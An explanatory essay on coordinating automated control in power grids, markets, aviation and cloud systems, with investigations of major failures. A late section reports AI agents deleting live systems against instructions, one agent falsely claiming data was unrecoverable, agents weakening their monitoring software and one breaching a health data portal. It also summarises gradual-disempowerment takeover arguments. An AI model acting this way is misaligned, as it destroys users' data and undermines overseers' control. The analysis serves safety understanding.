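Suppose 1,000 home batteries have to supply 2 megawatts between them. An operator could arrange this in four ways.

- **Central command.** One computer tells each battery to supply 2 kilowatts. The operator knows what to expect, but the computer has to reach every battery, and a mistake in its program affects them all.
- **Price signals.** The operator announces a price, and each owner's software decides whether to sell. Owners keep control, but the operator has to guess how many will respond.
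- **Negotiation between programs.** A program for each battery makes an offer, and the programs revise their offers until the total is 2 megawatts.
- **A common rule.** Each battery measures the grid's frequency and supplies more power as the frequency falls. This needs no messages and works within seconds, but somebody has to choose the rule in advance and work out what all the batteries will do together.

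Most grids combine several of these. In automatic generation control, every area follows the same formula, and a central program in each area sends instructions to its power stations. Protective relays mostly follow a common rule with different delays. In another of Glavic's examples, two relays guard the same feeder. The relay nearer the fault opens its breaker quickly, and the other waits longer and acts only if the first has failed.

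### An auction for electricity

Negotiation between programs is the least familiar of the four, but researchers tried it early. A Swedish project that began in 1996 gave electrical devices small programs called HomeBots, which bid against each other for power. When electricity was short, the utility's program bought some back by raising its bid.

In an invented example of such an auction, a house has three devices but only 5 kilowatts available. Each HomeBot has a formula for how much power its device should take at a given price.

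| Price per kilowatt-hour | Water heater | Room heater | Car charger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 cents | 1.8 kW | 2.8 kW | 1.6 kW | 6.2 kW |
| 18 cents | 1.2 kW | 2.2 kW | 0.4 kW | 3.8 kW |
| 15 cents | 1.5 kW | 2.5 kW | 1.0 kW | 5.0 kW |

At 12 cents the devices request more power than is available, and at 18 cents they leave some unused. At the third price, demand matches the available power. The car charger gives up the most power because its owner minds waiting least. If the utility had simply announced a price of 12 cents, it would have discovered the overload only after the devices had switched on.

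In one of the project's simulations, the programs reached agreement in three rounds. The researchers tested the equipment in a demonstration house and a residential area. They argued that the method could handle millions of devices because programs can combine bids street by street before passing them on, but these tests were too small to show whether it can. The method also assumes that programs bid honestly and that willingness to pay reflects need, but a household with little money might bid low for heating it badly needs.

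### Virtual power plants

The large systems in use today rely mainly on central command. A virtual power plant consists of many small batteries, chargers, solar units or appliances that software directs as if they were one power station. For example, a company might manage 10,000 home batteries, each able to supply 5 kilowatts for two hours.

1. **Forecast.** The software predicts that 85 per cent of the batteries will be connected and charged tomorrow evening, which gives 42.5 megawatts.
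2. **Bid.** The company offers the grid operator 40 megawatts from 7 to 9 p.m. and keeps the rest as a margin.
3. **Instruction.** The operator accepts. At 7 p.m. 8,450 batteries respond, and the software tells each one to supply about 4.7 kilowatts.
4. **Measured response.** Meters report what the batteries deliver. When 150 of them drop out, the software raises the others to 4.8 kilowatts. The operator later pays for the measured energy.

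This is closed-loop use, since nobody approves the instruction to each battery. A battery's contribution is easy to measure if it has its own meter. The reduction from switching off an appliance is harder to measure because it depends on what the household would otherwise have used, which the company can only estimate. If a household uses 1 kilowatt and the company estimates that it would otherwise have used 3, the company claims a reduction of 2.

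With so many batteries, the total power available is predictable. If each battery has an independent 15 per cent chance of being unavailable, the number available will typically vary by only about 36, or 0.2 megawatts. A single 40-megawatt generator, by contrast, either starts or doesn't. But this calculation holds only if the batteries become unavailable independently, and they share a communications network and a control program. A cloud outage or a faulty update could remove all 40 megawatts at once.

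In a planned test in California on 29 July 2025, more than 100,000 home batteries supplied an average of 535 megawatts between 7 and 9 p.m., according to the consultancy Brattle Group. That is about 5 kilowatts per battery, and the total matched the output of a medium-sized gas power station. The test shows that the companies can direct this many batteries at once, but because it was planned, it doesn't show how many would be charged and connected in an unexpected emergency. The research company Wood Mackenzie (2025) put the capacity of virtual power plants in North America at 37.5 gigawatts. This figure counts what customers' equipment could contribute, not what it has delivered at any one moment.

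These systems coordinate over long distances, as the forecast requires, and act within minutes or less. But most of their work is prediction and arithmetic, which a program wouldn't need to reason in words to do.

### Germany's 50.2 hertz problem

A rule that is sensible for one device can be dangerous when many devices follow it. European grids run at 50 hertz, and the frequency rises when supply exceeds demand. According to Döring, of the consultancy Ecofys, rules introduced in 2005 and 2006 required small German generators, including solar units, to switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. At the time, there was too little solar power for this to affect the grid as a whole.

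*Grid-related ancillary services*, from the German economy ministry (BMWi), cites a study which found that by 2011 about 9 gigawatts of solar power could shut down at once on a sunny day. The reserves of the whole connected European grid could cover a loss of only 3 gigawatts.

If a fault elsewhere had left the grid with 2 gigawatts too much power, disconnecting 2 gigawatts of solar would have solved the problem. The rule would instead have disconnected 9 gigawatts, turning the surplus into a shortage of 7. The frequency would then have fallen towards 49.5 hertz, another common setting for automatic disconnection. BMWi reports that wind farms and other small plants with a capacity of 27 gigawatts would have switched off at that point, even though the grid was already short of power.

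Every solar unit would have worked as its makers intended, so tests of individual units could not have revealed the danger. Engineers had to add up the responses of all the units, which they did before the rule caused a blackout.

*Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), by the engineering body FNN, set out three fixes. Two make a unit reduce its output gradually as the frequency rises. Under the German standard for new units, output falls by 40 per cent for each hertz above 50.2, so 9 gigawatts of solar would drop by only about 0.36 gigawatts at 50.3 hertz. The third, for units that could not do this, gives different types of unit different cut-off frequencies. If the cut-offs for 9 gigawatts were spread evenly between 50.2 and 51.5 hertz, a rise of a tenth of a hertz would disconnect about 0.7 gigawatts, which the reserves could cover.

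The repair took far longer than changing a number in a central program would have. FNN counted about 315,000 units with a capacity above 10 kilowatts, and technicians would have to visit most of the sites because only much larger systems allowed remote changes. FNN estimated that the work would take about three years and cost €65 million to €175 million, or roughly €200 to €560 per unit.

In July 2012 a government ordinance made the changes compulsory. About 90,000 units of between 30 and 100 kilowatts were due for an upgrade by May 2014, but pv magazine (2014) reported delays because grid companies, owners, installers and manufacturers all had to take part. According to pv Europe, every solar system above 10 kilowatts installed before 2012 has since been upgraded. Smaller systems were exempt, which is safe only while their combined output stays well within the reserves. An amendment then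 required the 49.5 hertz setting to be corrected at about 21,000 other plants.

### A million car chargers

Electric cars can create the same problem through demand. Suppose a million cars are plugged in, each with a 7-kilowatt charger, and a cheap tariff begins at midnight. If every charger starts on the stroke of midnight, demand jumps by

1,000,000 × 7 kW = 7 GW

This is as large as the shortage in the German example. Each owner has chosen sensibly and responded to the price signal as intended.

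If each charger instead waits for a random time of up to 600 seconds, demand rises by an average of

7,000 MW ÷ 600 s ≈ 12 MW per second

The chargers don't need to communicate for their combined power demand to rise nearly as smoothly as if a central computer had scheduled every car. About 1,667 start in an average second, and chance typically changes that number by only about 41, which is about 0.3 megawatts of demand.

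In Britain, the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 require new home and workplace chargers to wait a random time of up to 600 seconds before they start charging or change their rate. The maximum can be raised remotely to 1,800 seconds, and the owner can cancel a delay. To help the grid, the regulations also make chargers avoid weekday peak hours unless the owner chooses otherwise. One of those peaks ends at 10 p.m., and without random delays a huge number of cars could start charging together then.

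A rise of 12 megawatts per second is still about 700 megawatts per minute, which may be faster than power stations can follow. The longer delay lowers it to about 230 megawatts per minute. Neither delay reduces the total, which still reaches 7 gigawatts. If a hundred of these cars share a local transformer with 500 kilowatts to spare, they overload it after about seven minutes. Preventing that requires a limit on the total, set for example by a central command or an auction like the HomeBots'.

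### AI in air traffic control

Each air traffic controller directs the aircraft in one sector of airspace. Controllers coordinate mainly by agreeing with the controllers of neighbouring sectors where and at what height aircraft will cross the boundary. In the United States, AI has been introduced to advise on traffic flow, while British researchers have tested programs that direct simulated aircraft.

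The American system, SMART, combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and staffing, to predict where traffic will exceed capacity. According to Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route centers*, specialists at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) study the data and send recommendations to a national command centre, which passes them to the facilities concerned. Local managers there decide whether to act. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart, so SMART's role is advisory.

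SMART began working with live air traffic around Washington on 21 September 2026. By 10 November it had helped to reroute 180 flights, fewer than four a day. The FAA reported average savings of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight, or about 30 hours of flying time in total. These figures depend on an estimate of the time and fuel each flight would have used on its original route, and they leave out any delay to other aircraft on the new route.

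The FAA then extended the system to all 22 centres that handle high-altitude traffic. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that more than two dozen lawmakers had asked for a pause until the agency answered questions about safety, training and a planned 90-day evaluation. The announcement of the expansion came 50 days after the launch and did not address their questions about testing and training.

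Britain's Project Bluebird is more ambitious, but its agents have not controlled real aircraft. The air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter built a simulation of British airspace. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which two programs used the simulation to take a version of the exam for trainee controllers. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon uses an optimiser to search for efficient flight paths. Neither is a language model. Each directed traffic through a fictional sector in three 30-minute exercises while instructors graded it.

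| Skill | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Controlling | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Planning | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Coordination | Pass | Fail | Pass |

Both programs kept aircraft the required 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. The safety failures involved another requirement, that trainees give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more. The assessor found one unsafe instruction by Hawk and six cases in which it had not ensured separation. Runtime assurance makes the same distinction between equipment that is within its limits now and equipment that can stay within them.

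In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon of NATS says that in the first exam the researchers had to limit how far ahead one program planned so that it could keep up in real time. The program then struggled with long-term planning and teamwork. The exam was easier in one respect than a controller's job because the agreements with neighbouring sectors were fixed in advance. Carvell and colleagues therefore tested whether a program could keep an agreement, but not whether it could negotiate one.

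In other trials, an agent directed recorded traffic between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London, while human controllers directed recorded traffic in the layer above. Karp and Iannotta describe plans for a 2026 trial in which an agent would receive live data through a one-way connection and direct copies of the aircraft in the simulator. The trial would be safe because no instruction could reach a pilot. It would be only partly live, however, because once the agent turned a simulated aircraft off the real one's course, the simulator would have to predict the rest of its flight.

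| Trial | Traffic | Who directs real aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| SMART | Live | Human controllers, with AI advice on traffic flow |
| Bluebird exam | Simulated, in a fictional sector | No real aircraft |
| Bluebird over London | Recorded | No real aircraft |
| Bluebird's planned 2026 trial | Live data, simulated responses | Human controllers, without the agent |

According to ATI, another planned trial, Operation Blue Skies, will use AI to suggest small altitude changes for real flights over the North Atlantic so that they leave fewer warming contrails. The changes will go through normal air traffic control.

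### Programs that make the same mistakes

The German solar units failed to share the work because they all had the same setting. Language-model agents could have a similar weakness if many companies build them on the same few models, since a flaw in one model could appear in all the agents that use it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists this among the dangers of networks of agents.

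Statistics shows why this matters even if the average error rate stays the same. Suppose *N* agents each make a mistake with probability *p*, and any two have a correlation of ρ between their mistakes. The share of agents that are wrong at one time then has a standard deviation of

√( *p*(1 − *p*) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*] )

With 1,000 agents and a 1 per cent error rate, an average of 10 agents make a mistake at a time. If the mistakes are independent, the standard deviation is about 3, so more than 20 at once would be very unusual. If the correlation between mistakes is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 32. Usually fewer than 10 agents make a mistake, but occasionally a great many do. Adding more agents barely reduces the spread relative to the average, because the part caused by correlation does not shrink as the number of agents grows.

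Experiments suggest that AI models' errors are substantially correlated. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the most accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies. Buying from two suppliers may therefore help less than an operator expects. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, AI systems that wrote separate versions of the same program also shared mistakes.

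Those experiments used exam questions and a short programming task, so they do not measure the correlation for agents that run equipment. Xia's simulated feeder comes closer, because wrong phase records there caused errors in both a simple script and Claude models. Using a different model would not have removed this shared cause.

Shared mistakes do the most damage when agents also act at the same time, as many trading programs did in the 2010 Flash Crash. Random delays would give people time to notice the mistake, but a thousand agents that misread the same forecast would still all do the wrong thing within ten minutes. A limit enforced outside the agents is more effective. If the grid operator allows each virtual power plant to change its output by at most 5 megawatts per minute, 20 of them can change the total by at most 100 megawatts per minute, even if they all make the same mistake.

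Similarity among devices can be useful. A grid relies on governors that respond to frequency in compatible ways, and an operator can predict the behavior of a thousand identical devices more easily than that of a thousand different ones. The German repair kept a common rule but made the response gradual instead of sudden.

### Could a network become too costly to interrupt?

Wiener worried that people would notice a machine's mistake too late to stop it. With a network, people could also see the mistake and have a working off switch, but be unable to use it without causing too much harm.

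In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Andrew Critch imagines an extreme case in which companies automate their management one after another and trade increasingly among themselves. People come to depend on what the companies produce while understanding less and less of what the companies do. No single program plans a takeover, and replacing any one company would change little, because competition would push its successor in the same direction. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues more broadly that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation, and that this pressure to serve people would weaken as AI replaced them.

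Applied to infrastructure, the argument runs as follows.

1. Automated control is cheaper or better than the alternative, so operators adopt it.
2. Other systems come to depend on it.
3. The old equipment and skills that could replace it disappear.
4. Stopping it therefore becomes more expensive, until people leave it running even when they suspect that something is wrong.
5. Nobody can fix this alone, because whoever stops first bears the cost while the rest of the network carries on.

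The first premise holds only in some cases. Learned controllers saved energy in commercial cooling plants, and the FAA expanded SMART quickly. Yet Carvell and colleagues note that after more than fifty years of research, no system in operation makes air traffic controllers' decisions for them. Safety rules and the difficulty of the work can delay adoption for decades.

Germany's solar units support the second premise. They were negligible when the rule was written, but within about six years the grid could not safely lose them all at once. Nobody had decided that the grid should depend on them. Bainbridge's argument about fading skills supports the third premise, though an operator can slow the loss by paying for practice and maintaining old equipment.

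An example with invented figures illustrates the fourth premise. Engineers suspect a flaw in the software of a large virtual power plant and estimate a 10 per cent chance that it will cause €1 billion of damage, an expected loss of €100 million. Switching the software off costs only €10 million while gas power stations can take over, so the operator switches it off. Ten years later, the gas power stations have closed, and switching the software off would cause blackouts costing €500 million. If the engineers gave the same warning then, the operator would be justified in leaving the software on, because switching it off would cost more than the expected loss.

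The best reply to the argument is that people can often correct a system without stopping it. Society depended too heavily on the electric grid to switch it off long before anyone proposed putting AI in it, yet engineers have kept replacing its parts while it runs. Germany changed its solar units one at a time while the rest kept producing power. An operator who suspects a problem with a virtual power plant could likewise move a tenth of its batteries to different software and compare the results, if the batteries accept instructions from more than one company.

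The German case was easy in several respects. The flaw was a single known number, the units did not adapt to the repair, and no owner had much to gain from keeping the old setting. A network of learning programs would be harder to correct if its harmful behaviour came from how the programs responded to each other, because changing one program could alter what the others did.

The fifth premise is true of a single company but not of a government, which can make everyone change together. Germany's ordinance did so for solar units, and Britain required random delays in chargers before electric cars were common enough to cause a crisis. Kulveit and colleagues answer that governments may also come to depend on AI and lose the ability or the incentive to intervene. These two cases do not test that claim, because the officials and engineers who wrote the rules did not depend on the devices they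 regulated.

The fourth premise is easier to check for a particular network. An operator could switch off one virtual power plant for an hour each year, when reserves are ample, and record the cost of replacing its output. If the cost rises every year, the operator has a warning while there is still time to build a substitute.

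## Investigations of failures

Switching off a piece of software once a year would show operators in advance how much depends on it. But engineers have learned most of what they know about such dependence from unplanned failures, which investigators have reconstructed minute by minute and sometimes second by second. Of six well-documented failures between 2003 and 2025, only the stalling of San Francisco's robotaxis involved AI. Conventional automation played a part in the other five, and many of its weaknesses would remain if an AI program took over the same job.

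### Silent alarms in Ohio

On 14 August 2003 about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario lost power, some of them for four days. The trouble began in Ohio, in the control room of a utility called FirstEnergy. Its software sounded an alarm when a line tripped or a reading crossed a limit, and the operators took silence to mean that the grid was fine. Shortly after 2:14 p.m. the alarm program stalled while processing a single event. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives the sequence:

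- **2:32 p.m.** A neighbouring utility, AEP, phoned about a line that had briefly tripped. FirstEnergy had no alarm or record of it.
- **2:41 p.m.** The main alarm server failed, and its programs moved automatically to a backup. The alarm program moved in its stalled state, and the backup failed 13 minutes later.
- **3:05 p.m.** FirstEnergy lost the first of three major lines.
- **3:08 p.m.** Computer staff restarted the main server. Its diagnostics showed every program running, but the alarms were still frozen, and the staff did not check with the control room.
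- **3:42 p.m.** The staff learned that the alarms were not working. They discussed a full restart with the operators, who decided against it because the grid was already in a precarious state and they would have had even fewer tools until the restart finished.
- **4:06 p.m.** Another major line tripped. Within about six minutes the failure had spread across the region and broken the grid into islands.

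The operators therefore had almost two hours to act. The rest of their software was still collecting valid measurements, and they could have searched the screens by hand if they had known they needed to. This would have been slow at times, because screens that normally refreshed in one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds while both servers were down.

FirstEnergy's operators were the uninformed supervisors Wiener had warned about, although other people had the information they lacked. The computer staff had received automatic messages about the failing servers but did not pass them on. AEP and the regional coordinator, MISO, had accurate data about FirstEnergy's lines. MISO's operators missed the signals that breakers had opened, partly because they had to look up which line each breaker belonged to.

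NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) holds the operators partly responsible because they went more than 90 minutes without a new alarm before suspecting a fault. But a lack of new alarms is weak evidence of a fault, and FirstEnergy's system had no alarm for the failure of the alarms, which a test signal every minute would have provided. The task force's first recommendation was broader and called for mandatory reliability rules with penalties, which the US Congress provided for in 2005.

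### One sensor on the 737 MAX

The pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft knew that something was wrong but had only seconds to work out what. Boeing had added a program called MCAS to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s. When the nose pointed too steeply into the oncoming air, MCAS turned the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS followed a fixed rule and used no AI. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could activate it in normal flight.

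On 29 October 2018 the sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down for up to ten seconds at a time. The pilots, whose manual did not mention MCAS, could interrupt it with switches on the control wheel, but it started again five seconds after they let go. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report that MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

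Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the fault within a few seconds and cut the power to the motor that moves the tail. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption by moving the tail in a simulator, without simulating the other effects of a false sensor reading. In the real aircraft, the false reading that caused the wrong command also made the control column shake and set off warnings about speed and altitude, which distracted the pilots who had to correct it.

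After the Lion Air crash in October 2018, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots how to cut power to the motor that moves the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. In March 2019 the crew of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX did so, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabilizer by hand. They restored the power, the automatic control software MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

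The FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and shuts off if they disagree. It also acts only once for each high reading, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. MCAS can shut off without identifying which sensor is wrong because the aircraft can fly safely without it. A program that keeps a power grid in balance cannot simply shut off when its sensors disagree.

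### A five-second pause

On 6 May 2010, in what is now called the Flash Crash, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The crash followed an investment fund's attempt to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The fund used a conventional program that, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

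The rule makes sense if heavy trading means plenty of buyers. But high-frequency traders, firms whose programs hold contracts very briefly, were passing the contracts back and forth among themselves. Volume rose although few people wanted to keep what they bought, and the fund's program responded by selling faster.

A simplified equation shows how this can run away. Suppose other business amounts to *B* contracts a minute, and each contract the fund sells changes hands *k* times. The fund's sales *s* then follow

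*s*(next minute) = 0.09 × (*B* + *k* × *s*(this minute))

If *B* is 10,000 and each contract changes hands once, sales settle at about 990 a minute. If each contract changes hands ten times, sales climb towards 9,000 a minute. Above about eleven times, sales grow without limit, as in a feedback loop whose gain is too high. The rule does not slow the sales when the price falls.

In the 13 minutes from 2:32 p.m., the fund sold about 35,000 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Long-term investors together sold about 80,000 and bought only 50,000. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange, CME, stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. During such a pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completes none, according to IFM, a training institute for the futures industry. The pause is meant to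 keep falling prices from triggering automatic sales that push prices down further.

The price stopped falling and began to recover. According to FIA, the futures industry's trade association, the gap between buying and selling prices also quickly returned to normal. The pause began exactly when the contract reached its lowest price of the day, which is good evidence that it helped, although with only one event, we can't rule out that the price was about to recover anyway. The safeguard did not have to identify the cause of the fall. It also didn't stop the fund's program, which kept selling until 2:51 p.m. as the market rose.

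The pause covered only the futures contract. Buyers for many individual shares had also begun to withdraw at about 2:45 p.m., and some shares briefly traded for a cent. US regulators later extended automatic pauses to individual shares.

The fund's own staff could have stepped in earlier. Practical Stock Investing's *Causes of the May 6th “flash crash* notes that the fund had made only one previous sale of this size. People handled part of that sale, which took five hours. This time the manager set no price limit and no point at which the program had to check with a person. Regulators took nearly five months to explain the crash in full, and CFTC's *STAFF REPORT ON MAY 6, 2010 MARKET EVENTS* dates their findings to 30 September.

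### Ninety seconds in Spain and Portugal

The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut power to more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal, and AI had no part in it. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up an expert panel to investigate. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the blackout as the first in Europe to begin with excessive voltage.

Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Spanish rules required most wind and solar plants to absorb it in fixed proportion to their output. For example, a solar plant that absorbs 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 megawatts would absorb only 10 units after cutting its output to 50 megawatts, even if the voltage were too high and it had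 to absorb 30 units to lower it enough.

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* follows the panel's account of the last half hour:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 p.m. | Power and voltage swing back and forth in two episodes. Operators calm the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which raises the voltage |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to climb as renewable plants reduce output |
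| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 megawatts |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France opens |

As with Germany's 50.2-hertz rule, each plant that disconnected to protect itself made matters worse for the others, because it stopped absorbing reactive power. Spain's grid also had little safety margin. It could run at up to 435 kilovolts, above the normal European limit of 420, and some plants only had to stay connected up to 435. Others disconnected at voltages below the level that the rules required them to withstand.

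The automatic defence plans worked as designed, but their designers had prepared mainly for a shortage of generation, when frequency falls and disconnecting customers restores the balance. When voltage is too high, disconnecting customers tends to raise it further, because lightly loaded lines produce reactive power.

Shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power, could have helped the operators, but only about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. The operators switched the reactors by hand. They had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the swings made the voltage too low, and had no time to reconnect them. According to pv magazine, they also had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and the amount generators supplied. Several conventional power stations were supplying less voltage support than they should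 have.

*Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (UK Energy Research Centre, 2026) adds that the Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, had already identified the rule for renewable plants as a weakness and was waiting for permission to change it. Since March 2026, plants that pass a test have been able to follow voltage instructions in real time. *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables* (Acosta, 2026) reports that 15 of a possible 32.5 gigawatts had qualified by the end of October. This figure is the capacity the operator can call on, since not all qualified plants provide the service continuously.

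### Two programs and an outdated plan

Part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud-computing company, failed on 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how two copies of the same program came into conflict over the list of internet addresses through which customers reach a database service called DynamoDB. The speed of the failure did not depend on any physical process.

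1. A planning program regularly writes a new plan that shows which servers should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the enactor, put these plans into effect. They work independently so that the service can survive the loss of one.
2. One enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use. It then ran into unusually long delays.
3. Meanwhile, a second enactor applied a much newer plan and began to delete old ones.
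4. The first enactor, relying on its earlier check, overwrote the new plan with its old one.
5. The second enactor deleted that old plan, which was now the one in use. Every address for the service in that region disappeared.

The deletion also left the records in a state that blocked further automatic updates, so engineers had to repair them manually. They found the cause in 50 minutes and restored the addresses after just over two and a half hours. Other services were affected until the following afternoon, more than 14 hours after the failure began.

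AWS ran several enactors for reliability, but the fault could not have occurred with only one. The newest plan was correct, so a better planner would not have prevented the fault. The first enactor needed to check the age of its plan again when it wrote the changes. A safety gate for an AI agent can have the same flaw. If the gate approves a switching action and the agent carries it out two minutes later, the approval is based on a grid state that may have changed.

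AWS then switched off the planner and the enactors worldwide until it could fix them. This is relevant to the worry that a network may become too disruptive to interrupt, because a very large company could do without automation for a time even though it had described that automation as crucial.

### Robotaxis waiting for an answer

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis in the city, which use AI to drive, treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car first sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that requests came in faster than staff could answer them.

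A small imbalance is enough to cause this. In an invented example, cars send 40 requests a minute and the staff can answer 30. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 20 minutes. If requests then fall to 20 a minute, clearing the backlog takes another hour. The same staff would have no backlog on an ordinary day. The Voice of San Francisco similarly reports few problems early in the power cut and a growing overload by evening.

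The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. People had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

Waymo had chosen to have its cars wait for staff approval rather than proceed unless staff vetoed the move, so a car that got no answer stayed where it was. This default is cautious for one car at one junction, but it blocked the streets when a power cut made hundreds of cars need help at once. Stanford CIS, Stanford University's centre for internet law, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to release them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

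Philip Koopman, a safety researcher quoted in Fortune (2025), considered this a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. Waymo's fixes suggest that both contributed. The company has changed its emergency procedures and, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), can now alert the whole fleet to a regional power cut so that the cars cross dark junctions without requesting confirmation.

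### AI agents with access to live systems

Language-model agents have also caused failures, mostly in software and data, but nobody has published investigations of them as thorough as those of the blackouts. The accounts come from customers, journalists and the companies involved.

In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although its user, the investor Jason Lemkin, had told it to change nothing. The agent wrote that he could not recover the data, but he did. In response, Replit separated test databases from live ones so that an agent's experiments would no longer affect customers' records.

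The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system two months earlier. The agent deleted the system's environment in order to rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour interruption to a service that shows AWS customers their costs. Amazon called this a human error because an engineer had broader permissions than intended, and it began to require a second person's review for access to live systems. The agent also chose a destructive way to do its job, which the permissions allowed. An operator of equipment can control permissions more easily than an agent's choices, since limits on permissions still apply if the company switches to another agent.

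By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). OpenAI has also described agents that weakened the software monitoring them.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Because the agent belonged to another organisation, the people who ran the portal could not limit its permissions or switch it off, and had only the portal's own security to protect them.

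An operator can often restore a deleted database from a backup. A similar mistake at a pumping station or a substation could break equipment that takes months to replace, so the small losses in these cases are a poor guide to the damage the same behaviour would do there.

### Recurring causes

False information that looks normal does more harm than missing information, because it gives nobody a reason to check. In 2003 FirstEnergy's chart printers kept scrolling after the computer behind them had locked up, and the pens drew a flat line at the last valid reading. No record shows that anyone noticed. AWS had designed its customer-support site to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond. During the 2025 outage the system responded with invalid answers, so the site locked out legitimate customers. The sensor on the Lion Air flight also kept supplying a false reading.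 Xia's falsified solar reports got past an ordinary safety gate in much the same way.

Many of the failures grew because devices protected themselves individually. AWS's load balancers, which share traffic among servers, regularly test each server and stop using any that fails. During the outage they tested new servers before the network settings had reached them, so they repeatedly removed healthy servers and restored them when they passed the next test. The extra work slowed the testing, and the software then withdrew whole groups of servers. Engineers stopped this by switching off the automatic withdrawal. AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove, similar to a limit on how fast a virtual power plant may change its output. Nothing limited how many of Spain's generators or Waymo's cars could drop out together.

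In several cases the people in charge lacked information they needed, either because only someone else had it or because nobody did. Spain's grid operators could not see the rooftop solar systems that disconnected as the voltage rose. In San Francisco, Waymo's hotline for emergencies was overloaded during the power cut. The city's emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

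Recovery also tends to be the least tested part of a system. After AWS restored the missing addresses, the software that manages its physical servers tried to reconnect to all of them. There were so many servers that the attempts timed out before the software could finish, and it then started them again. Engineers had no established procedure for this and needed about three hours to get it working. In Spain, several attempts to restart regional grids from scratch failed. The country's competition regulator said in October 2026 that nobody had ever fully tested the restoration process (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). The ENTSO-E panel recommends realistic restart tests every three years.

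### Would better controllers have helped?

Faster or more capable control might have prevented some of these failures, but in others a program acted too quickly on a bad instruction.

| Failure | AI involved? | Time for someone to act | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 blackout | No | Almost two hours | A separate program that watched the grid data and the alarms |
| Flash Crash | No | Minutes | A price limit in the selling program |
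| 737 MAX crashes | No | Seconds at a time | A comparison of two sensors |
| Iberian blackout | No | About a minute, after half an hour of unusual swings | Automatic voltage control |
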